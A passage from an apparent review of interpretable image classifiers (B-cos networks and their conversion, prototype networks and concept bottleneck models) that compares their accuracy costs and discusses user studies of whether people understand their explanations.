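| ViT-Ti (tiny transformer) | 90 | 60.0% | −10.3 |
| ViT-B (base transformer) | 90 | 74.4% | −0.9 |
| ViT-L (large transformer) with convolutional stem | 90 | 77.8% | −0.1 |

On the short schedule, the B-cos versions of the 11 convolutional networks were on average 1.1 points less accurate than the standard versions. ResNet-50 had the smallest loss, at 0.2 points, but its gap grew on the long schedule, which raised the B-cos version by 3.6 points and the standard version by 4.8.

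The long training recipe had been optimised for standard ConvNeXt networks, and Böhle and colleagues expect similar tuning to improve the B-cos versions significantly. That is plausible, since a recipe tuned for one design rarely suits another equally well. Without that tuning, the B-cos ConvNeXt-Tiny is five points less accurate than the standard version.

Small transformers lose more accuracy than large ones. Slow learning seems to explain part of the loss, because training both versions for another 90 epochs narrowed the gap from 10.3 to 8.4 points for ViT-Ti and from 5.2 to 3.9 for ViT-S. The extra training widened the gap for two convolutional networks, from 1.1 to 2.1 points for ResNet-18 and from 0.8 to 2.3 for DenseNet-121.

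B-cos networks have no bias terms, so Böhle and colleagues also compared them with standard networks trained without biases. The B-cos versions were at least as accurate in nine of the 11 cases, and the ResNet-101 version was 6.2 points more accurate. Böhle and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy disappears when neither network has biases.

Some of those bias-free baselines are suspiciously weak. The figures imply that the bias-free ResNet-101 scored about 70.1%, less than the shallower bias-free ResNet-50 at 73.5%, so the deeper network probably trained badly. The comparison helps explain where the accuracy loss comes from, but it is a poor measure of the accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable network, since nobody choosing a standard network has a reason to remove its biases.

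### Converting a pretrained network

Training from scratch wastes the computation already spent on existing networks, and for the largest models that can mean millions of dollars. B-cosification avoids this by turning a trained standard network into a B-cos network in two stages. The first stage rewrites the network without changing its outputs:

1. B-cos networks take six colour values per pixel, and standard networks take three. After the usual normalisation, the value for $1-r$ is the value for $r$ with its sign reversed. The method therefore halves each first-layer weight and gives the matching new channel the negative of that half. With a weight of 0.8 and a normalised red value of 0.5, the old layer computes $0.8\times0.5=0.4$, and the new one computes $0.4\times0.5+(-0.4)(-0.5)=0.4$.
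2. The ReLU activations stay, because they keep the network dynamic linear.
3. The weights keep their original lengths. B-cos networks normally rescale them to length 1, but a normalisation layer that follows a unit cancels the effect of longer weights anyway.

The resulting B-cos network, with $B=1$ and biases, gives the same predictions as before. The second stage sets $B$ to 2, deletes the biases and fine-tunes the network for up to 90 epochs. Arya and colleagues also tried making these changes gradually, but making them at once worked about as well and was simpler.

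The table compares the converted networks with standard and B-cos networks trained for the same total of 180 epochs. The first column shows the standard networks before the extra training.

| Network | Standard, pretrained | Standard, trained further | Converted to B-cos | B-cos from scratch, trained further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1% | 76.8% | 76.5% | 75.6% |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9% | 77.7% | 77.3% | 75.6% |
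| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 76.1% | 76.3% | 73.8% |
| ViT-Ti | 70.3% | 72.1% | 69.3% | 63.7% |
| ViT-S | 74.4% | 76.4% | 75.2% | 72.5% |
| ViT-B | 75.3% | 75.8% | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| ViT-L with convolutional stem | 77.9% | 77.6% | 77.1% | 77.7% |

Arya and colleagues report that conversion improved on the pretrained network in five of 12 cases. When the standard network received equal training, conversion improved on it in only two, and accuracy was about 0.8 points lower on average across all 12. That loss is still small, and a variant that does rescale the weights to length 1 did better on mid-sized transformers. It brought ViT-B to 76.9%, 1.1 points above the equally trained standard network.

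The converted networks' explanations were about as good as those of B-cos networks trained from scratch. On the grid pointing game, the converted ResNet-50 scored 92.4%, the B-cos network trained from scratch 90.4%, and the standard network's own linear summary 24.8%. When Arya and colleagues converted a ResNet-18, raising $B$ from 1 to 2 improved both the pointing score, from 33.8% to 87.4%, and accuracy, from 70.7% to 71.5%.

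Converting a network was on average 5.2 times faster than training a B-cos network from scratch to the same accuracy, and up to nine times faster. Conversion saved no time for the two largest transformers with convolutional stems. These figures leave out the original pretraining, so the saving applies only when a pretrained network is already available. The pretrained weights matter, because a converted ResNet-50 that started from random weights reached only 72.7% accuracy in the same 90 epochs.

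Arya and colleagues also converted a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 backbone, training it to reproduce the original's image vectors. CLIP can classify images without task-specific training by comparing them with class names. On ImageNet, the original scored 60% this way, and the model converted using ImageNet photographs scored 59%. Accuracy fell further on images unlike those photographs, a loss that could be easy to miss in an average over familiar benchmarks. It dropped from 54% to 37% on car models and from 58% to 38% on handwritten digits.

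The converted CLIP's maps located objects better than Grad-CAM maps of the original CLIP did. However, its sharpest maps explain a reweighted mixture of internal features that favours those most similar to the text. Maps for the image vector that the model actually classifies with were much more diffuse.

### Prototype networks

Accuracy figures for prototype networks on the CUB bird dataset are hard to compare across papers because they vary so much with the set-up. *Personalized Interpretability* lists ProtoPool at 85.5% and ProtoPNet at 79.2%. When *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* retrained both under common conditions in 2025, ProtoPool scored 18 points lower, at 67.3%, and fell behind ProtoPNet, at 70.2%. PIP-Net scored highest of the three, at 74.0%.

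Measuring how much an interpretable design reduces accuracy requires a comparison with the unmodified backbone. *ProtoQuant* (2026) reports one. Its backbone stays frozen, so the drop in accuracy comes almost entirely from the prototypes.

| Backbone | Unmodified, CUB | ProtoQuant, CUB | Other prototype networks, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.5% | 82.5% | PIP-Net 82.0%, ProtoPool 85.5% |
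| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 88.4% | 87.6% | PIP-Net 84.3%, LucidPPN 81.5% |
| DeiT-Small (a transformer) | 86.9% | 86.9% | ProtoViT 85.4%, ProtoPFormer 84.9% |

ProtoPool's accuracy of 85.5% is one point higher than its own backbone's, but the gain may have nothing to do with prototypes. The same figure appears in *Personalized Interpretability*, so it probably comes from earlier work with different training.

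Early prototype networks did poorly on ImageNet, and some recent ones still do. InfoDisent, a 2024 design, loses 13 points of accuracy with a ResNet-50 backbone. ProtoQuant loses 3.0 points with the same backbone (77.9% against a baseline of 80.9%), 1.3 with ConvNeXt-Large (82.9% against 84.1%) and 0.6 with the transformer ViT-B/16 (80.1% against 80.7%). The ViT-B/16 baseline averages patch features to suit the prototype layer. The standard ViT-B/16 scores 81.1%, so the practical loss is closer to 1 point.

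Those results use a large collection of prototypes, and accuracy falls further when explanations are shorter. On CUB with ConvNeXt-Tiny, ProtoQuant scored 87.8% with its full set of prototypes. Limiting each species to its ten most important prototypes cut accuracy to 67.2%. Further training raised it to 86.1%, about two points below the unmodified backbone. A prototype network's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many prototypes a user would have to read.

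The accuracy cost also depends on the backbone. *What You See is (Usually) What You Get* (2025), which builds a classifier that can use both images and genetic data, compared ProtoPNets with black-box networks on the images alone. The ProtoPNet had higher balanced accuracy with ResNet-50 (79.1% against 78.3%) and VGG-16 (72.4% against 70.1%), but lower with DenseNet-161 (80.5% against 84.0%). DenseNet-161 was the best backbone for both kinds of network, so the best ProtoPNet was 3.5 points less accurate than the best black-box network.

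These figures don't measure the quality of the prototypes. Baniecki and Biecek's bird classifier kept nearly all its accuracy when its prototypes were patches of cars.

### Concept bottleneck models

Judged only by accuracy, an ordinary concept bottleneck model seems to lose almost nothing compared with an unrestricted network. Almudévar and colleagues compared both with their own minimal model, which limits leakage. The table shows results for the minimal model at its strictest setting. AwA2 contains photographs of animals, and MPI3D contains images of a robot arm holding an object.

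| Dataset | Unrestricted network | Ordinary concept bottleneck | Strictest minimal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 77.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 91.6% | 91.1% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.1% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| MPI3D | 100% | 99.9% | 24.9% |

On MPI3D, the task was to name the object's shape, while the concepts described other properties, such as colour and size. Those concepts are nearly useless for the task, yet the ordinary model was right 99.9% of the time, which is only possible through leakage. On the photographs, where the concepts are relevant, restricting leakage lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 3.9 points.

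The number of concepts also has an ambiguous effect on accuracy. Using fewer concepts should lower accuracy, and it did for Espinosa Zarlenga's independently trained bird model, which leaked little. Accuracy barely fell for the jointly trained x-ray models, in which a single concept score could replace ten.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) tested how much accuracy the usual 112 CUB concepts can support by training classifiers on the human annotations alone (*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*). The best one identified 37.5% of the birds, compared with 72.6% for a jointly trained concept bottleneck model and 76.9% for a concept embedding model.

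A network could exceed 37.5%, because a single online worker annotated each photograph, sometimes marking parts that weren't visible, and because the network may detect shades of a colour that a yes-or-no label leaves out. But annotation noise would have to be very large to explain a gap of 35 points.

Much of the gap probably comes from the training labels, which are the same for every photograph of a species. These labels match the annotations of individual photographs only 82% of the time, but the models predict the labels with about 95% accuracy. A model that judged each concept only by what the photograph shows could not reach that accuracy, so the models must partly rely on recognising the species.

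Saralajew and colleagues then restricted how much of the image each concept score could depend on, and measured how accurately a linear layer could identify the species from the scores. With a ResNet-50, whose features can draw on the whole bird, the linear layer reached 72% accuracy. With BagNets limited to patches of 33, 17 and 9 pixels across, it reached 43%, 32% and 16%. Training the 33-pixel version on species as well as concepts raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

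The drop from 72% to 43% overstates the effect of the wider view, because BagNet is also a weaker network. In Hesse and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, it scored 64.2% against ResNet-50's 76.1%. Using small patches also did not ensure that the model scored each concept from the matching part of the bird. When trained on the species-level labels, it often scored body, wing and tail concepts from the head, which is the most distinctive part of many birds.

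Some evidence suggests that reducing leakage need not lower accuracy. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalised excess information in six kinds of concept bottleneck model on three datasets, and reports less leakage and higher class accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues' mildest penalty gave 78.3% accuracy on CUB, slightly more than the unrestricted network. A mild penalty can remove noise that was hurting the predictions. Accuracy falls when the penalty is strict enough to remove information that the task needs but the concepts lack.

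### Labels and training time

An interpretable model that matches a ResNet's accuracy can still take far more work to build. CUB's concept annotations took about 3.7 million judgements, because each photograph was labelled for 312 original attributes. The annotations are still too noisy to identify most of the birds. In medicine the annotators would have to be specialists. Language and vision-language models can supply the labels instead, but they may make systematic mistakes.

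Prototype networks need only class labels, and freezing the backbone speeds up training. *ProtoQuant* reports that an epoch on CUB took 11.5 seconds with the backbone frozen and 22.0 seconds when it was trained too. B-cos networks also need only class labels, but every layer has to be trained or fine-tuned.

### Is there a general trade-off?

Hesse and colleagues plotted the ImageNet accuracy of each network they tested against the best single-deletion score that any explanation achieved on it. More accurate networks tended to have lower deletion scores, which they present as the first large-scale confirmation of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. BagNet had the best deletion score and the lowest accuracy. Among the ResNets, adding depth lowered the deletion score more per point of accuracy gained than adding width did.

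Most of these networks are standard, so the finding is largely about how hard it is to explain standard networks with attribution maps. The test also favours networks that treat the parts of an image independently, such as BagNet, so some of the trade-off may come from the test itself.

Individual networks also depart from the trend. The B-cos ResNet-50 had a slightly better deletion score than the standard one, and their accuracies were only 0.2 points apart before fine-tuning. A correlation across existing networks doesn't determine how much accuracy a new design will lose.

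Rudin claims only that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict, so one good example is enough to support the claim for a given task. The prototype network that matched DeiT-Small on CUB could be such an example if a network with an opaque backbone counts as interpretable. Failures can't refute the claim, since better training might recover losses such as the five points that the B-cos ConvNeXt-Tiny lost. The claim gives developers a reason to look for an equally accurate interpretable model, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find one.

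Whether Rudin's suggested mandate would forbid a black box also depends on which models are compared. On the short schedule, the B-cos version of ResNet-50 comes within 0.2 points of the standard version, so a regulator who compared networks of the same architecture might ban the black box. A regulator who compared the best available models would allow it, because the best standard network in Böhle and colleagues' long-schedule comparison, ConvNeXt-Base, scores 84.1%, while their best B-cos network scores 80.2%.

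## Do people understand these models better?

An explanation can describe a model's computation accurately and still tell people little. BagNet's built-in explanation scored highest in the automatic tests of faithfulness, and BagNet follows a simple rule, choosing the class whose map contains the most evidence. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) showed people BagNet's maps for four bird species side by side and asked which species the network had chosen. Participants identified the network's choice 50.4% of the time when the network was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

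Automatic scores can't show whether people understand a model better, because they are computed without human participants. Three scores of how well a Grad-CAM map fits the object had almost no correlation with participants' confidence in the predictions. Kim and colleagues note that this result agrees with *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (2021), a study of heat maps with about 320 qualified submissions.

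In user studies, participants may predict the model's output, tell right predictions from wrong ones, judge whether two patches look alike, or report how much they trust the model. Someone can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a participant who predicts every output may not know which outputs are correct, and complete trust in the model means accepting all its mistakes.

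### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

Kim and colleagues recruited 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, with 50 in each of 19 studies. Most knew little about machine learning. The researchers compared Grad-CAM on a standard network with the built-in explanations of BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, on the CUB dataset of bird images. They hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

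In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four classes and tried to pick the correct class. The last column of the table covers only images that the network classified correctly.

| Explanation | Accepted right predictions | Accepted wrong predictions | Difference (points) | Chose the correct class out of four |
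|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 | 33.8% |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every type of explanation. The gap between their acceptance rates for correct and wrong predictions measures how well they distinguished the two kinds of prediction. On the bird images, this gap was larger for BagNet and ProtoPNet than for Grad-CAM, but on ImageNet it was 15.6 percentage points for Grad-CAM and only 1.6 for BagNet. Results also varied widely between participants, so neither ranking is reliable.

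Grad-CAM led in the distinction task, but its maps evidently gave participants only some idea of which class the network favoured, not of whether it was right. When the network was wrong, participants found the correct species only 26.4% of the time but identified the network's choice 53.6% of the time. Kim and colleagues give no comparable figures for wrong predictions by the prototype networks.

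The researchers had to simplify the prototype networks' explanations, which also put these networks at a disadvantage that is hard to measure. In pilot studies, people found ProtoTree's path of up to ten decisions overwhelming, so the final version showed most of the path and left participants to make only the last two decisions. Participants did understand decision trees, scoring 86.5% on questions about a simple one. For ProtoPNet, the researchers left out most technical details and focused on the matched patches.

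Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, their ratings had almost no correlation with the network's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the correlations were −0.25 and −0.52 in the two versions of the task. A negative correlation apparently meant agreement here, but neither was statistically significant. The ProtoPNet result is inconclusive because the reported p-values are consistent with about ten data points, too few to detect moderate agreement.

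Participants still wanted explanations. On average, they said a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they preferred it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. Most by-design models lose less accuracy than that. But the explanations participants had just used had helped them little, and they rated their own understanding lower after seeing their results.

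### Following ProtoPNet's arithmetic

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object that HIVE used ProtoPNet's oversized rectangles and hid its similarity scores. In their own Mechanical Turk experiments, they outlined the most active part of each similarity map instead. They tested six prototype networks on birds, cars and a small set of ImageNet animals. For comparison, they included ACE, a post-hoc method that groups similar image segments into concepts.

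Participants found most prototypes sensible when they saw them alone, from 52% for the worst network to 95% for TesNet. They rated matches between a prototype and a new image much lower. Over 1,984 comparisons, they judged 43.0% of TesNet's matches to be similar, 40.4% of ProtoPNet's and 31.7% of ProtoPool's. The post-hoc method ACE scored 30.6%, slightly below the prototype networks. Most of the time, people didn't see the resemblance that was supposed to explain the prediction, which fits the experiments showing that the networks' measure of similarity differs from people's.

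Davoodi and colleagues also asked participants to guess the network's output from its ten best-matching prototypes. Across 607 explanations from five networks, participants were right 96.0% of the time for ProtoPNet and 48.8% for ProtoPool, in which each prototype belongs to several classes.

The 96% is less impressive than it sounds. Each prototype came with a class number and a relative similarity score, so participants could add up the votes without looking at the pictures. The researchers also used only images for which ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's decision, which was true of just 12% of ProtoPool's decisions on the birds.

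*EPIC* (2025), which proposes a post-hoc prototype method, lists a result for ProtoPNet on a harder task. Participants saw an image with explanations for the network's two highest-scoring classes and had to tell them apart. They were right 51.5% of the time, no better than guessing. People can evidently follow how ProtoPNet counts its matches but have trouble judging the matches themselves.

Experts may differ from one another as much as from lay participants. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) had ten sonographers estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images with the help of a prototype model. The sonographers varied in trust, reliance on the model and performance, so an average can hide the fact that explanations don't help some people.

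### Letting people edit concepts

The best evidence on concept interventions comes from *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 342 participants each classified ten photographs as Le Conte's sparrow or the similar Savannah sparrow. One group worked alone, and a second saw the model's answer. A third also saw which of six concepts, such as "striped chest", the model had detected. The fourth could change those concepts and see the model's answer update.

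The groups scored 73%, 79%, 82% and 83% respectively. Both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people working alone, but not significantly better than people who saw only the model's answer. The model was right on 80% of the photographs, so participants could have matched that score by copying it.

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Without them, the group's accuracy rises to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people given the answer alone (p = 0.049). Bogani and colleagues accept that the people who edited may simply have been more engaged, but doubt that this explains the whole gain, because the same exclusion made no difference in their other study, on fraudulent emails. This defence is weak because removing the least active people from only one group favours that group, and the result is barely significant.

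People's edits were more encouraging. They changed 33% of the concepts the model got wrong and only 5% of those it got right, so they noticed some of its errors. However, the researchers had chosen photographs in which every concept was clearly visible and checked the labels by hand. The errors would have been harder to spot with the ordinary CUB labels.

In the email study of 363 participants, seeing the concepts helped people avoid repeating the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong, participants who saw concepts they couldn't edit were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the model's answer.

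*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* tested 104 lay people playing blackjack and 12 clinicians with dermatology expertise diagnosing images. The clinicians agreed with the model's first diagnosis 65.6% of the time on images where they edited concepts, and 81.8% of the time on the others. The model was right on 70% of the images, and the paper concludes that editing brought the clinicians' trust closer to the level the model's accuracy justified. But clinicians probably edited concepts when a diagnosis already looked doubtful, which would produce the same pattern.

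The blackjack players, by contrast, agreed with the model more often when they had edited concepts (86.7% versus 77.1%), but editing did not significantly improve their play. The paper warns that editing concepts can lead people to trust the model too much.

### No direct test of B-cos maps

No published study seems to have tested whether the contribution maps of a B-cos image classifier help people predict its output or notice its mistakes. In the closest study, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked 38 volunteers to rate, on a five-point scale, how interpretable the concepts were in FaCT, the B-cos network with a sparse autoencoder inside it. The volunteers rated these concepts much higher than the ordinary internal channels of a B-cos network.

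Some volunteers saw only the images that most activated a concept, while others also saw the contribution maps. Early-layer concepts were rated about half a point higher on average with the maps. However, the published comparison covers only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without the maps. Concepts selected for a low rating tend to score higher when other people rate them, even without the maps, so the selection may explain part of the gain.

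For text, five annotators in *B-cos LM* rated explanations of 50 examples on how well they understood each explanation and how much they agreed with it. They rated the B-cos explanations above those of three post-hoc methods. This suggests the B-cos explanations are plausible, but a person can agree with an explanation and still misjudge what the model will do.

### A stricter test of understanding

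*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, May 2026) tested only standard vision transformers, but its method could also be used to test by-design models. In earlier studies, researchers showed people example images for one of a model's internal features and asked which of two new images activated it. The new study repeated that test with examples that gave almost no information about the feature. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could rule out the wrong answer without understanding the feature. HIVE's four-way choice may allow similar shortcuts.

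Colin and colleagues removed the answer options. Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated an autoencoder feature, with RISE maps showing where the feature responded, and a synthetic image that also activated it. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph or described the feature in their own words.

The click score depends on how the clicked pixel ranks in the new photograph's RISE map. A pixel with the map's average value scores 50, the chance level, and the highest pixel scores 100. If the average value is higher than 80% of pixels and the clicked pixel is higher than 95%, the click is three-quarters of the way from average to best:

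$$50 + 50\times\frac{95-80}{100-80} = 87.5.$$

Software scored how well each description matched image crops showing the feature. Unrelated descriptions score about 0.19. The table gives results from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

| Network | Training | Click score | Description score | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 3.43 |
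| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 3.38 |

People understood the features of ViT-B better than those of the four general-purpose models of similar size. They were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest click score. Asking people whether they understand a model is therefore a poor substitute for testing their understanding. Features that responded in small, well-defined areas were easier to understand.

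Colin and colleagues also conclude that the gap does not reflect a trade-off with performance, because no benchmark correlated significantly with understanding. This is weak evidence because they tested only six networks. The correlation between click score and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, which would indicate a substantial trade-off if it held for more models.

Researchers could apply the method to ProtoPNet by replacing the autoencoder features with prototypes and asking people to click where each prototype would match in a new bird photograph. They could then compare the scores with those for features of the unmodified backbone to test whether prototypes are easier to understand. *DisParQ* already uses a similar, multiple-choice task. Its 120 participants saw a learned part and chose which of four regions matched it, or "none of the above".

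The description task would suit concept bottleneck models. If people looked at the images with the highest "black wing" scores and wrote "long beak", the name would be misleading. For FaCT, researchers could score clicks against the model's exact contribution maps instead of RISE maps, which are themselves post-hoc explanations. They would still need a common map to compare FaCT with other networks.

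Good scores on these tasks would show that people understand the parts of an explanation, but not that they can combine the parts to predict a class, or that they can tell when the prediction is wrong.

### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes and to give it too much weight. Someone who sees a woodpecker's red head matched to another red head may conclude that the network recognises woodpeckers by their heads, because a person would. A few such examples can make the whole model seem to reason like a person. Baniecki and Biecek, who built the bird classifier with car prototypes, warn that this bias can hide how little people understand of a prototype network, especially when the display shows only small patches.

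Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias. Their results fit that explanation, but the agreement task had no group that saw predictions without explanations, so they can't rule out that people accept a computer's answer by default.

Doctors also trust a system more when they agree with it. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians gave the system an average trust score of 7.55 when they agreed with its diagnosis and 4.8 when they didn't. Adding explanations raised trust by 17.5%. Clinicians who could see the system's confidence trusted its uncertain predictions as much as its confident ones. Doctors can reasonably trust a diagnosis that matches their own, but ignoring the system's stated uncertainty is harder to defend.

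Built-in explanations could plausibly be riskier than heat maps. A heat map leaves the reason for a prediction open, while a prototype or a named concept gives a reason in a form people use themselves. People may also be less likely to doubt an explanation when they are told it is the model's actual reasoning.

HIVE gives this argument little support. Participants accepted wrong predictions least often with ProtoPNet and most often with Grad-CAM. A prototype match gives people something specific to reject, such as a wing matched to a foot. In a concept bottleneck model, they can likewise reject a wrongly detected stripe. However, ProtoPNet's participants also had to rate the similarity of each match, which may have made them more careful than people who only looked at a heat map.

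The danger is probably greatest when even careful users would see nothing wrong with the explanation, as when a prototype depends on JPEG artefacts or a concept score encodes information beyond its concept. To isolate the effect of claiming that explanations come from the model's own computation, researchers could show two groups identical explanations, make that claim to only one group, and compare how many wrong predictions each group accepts.
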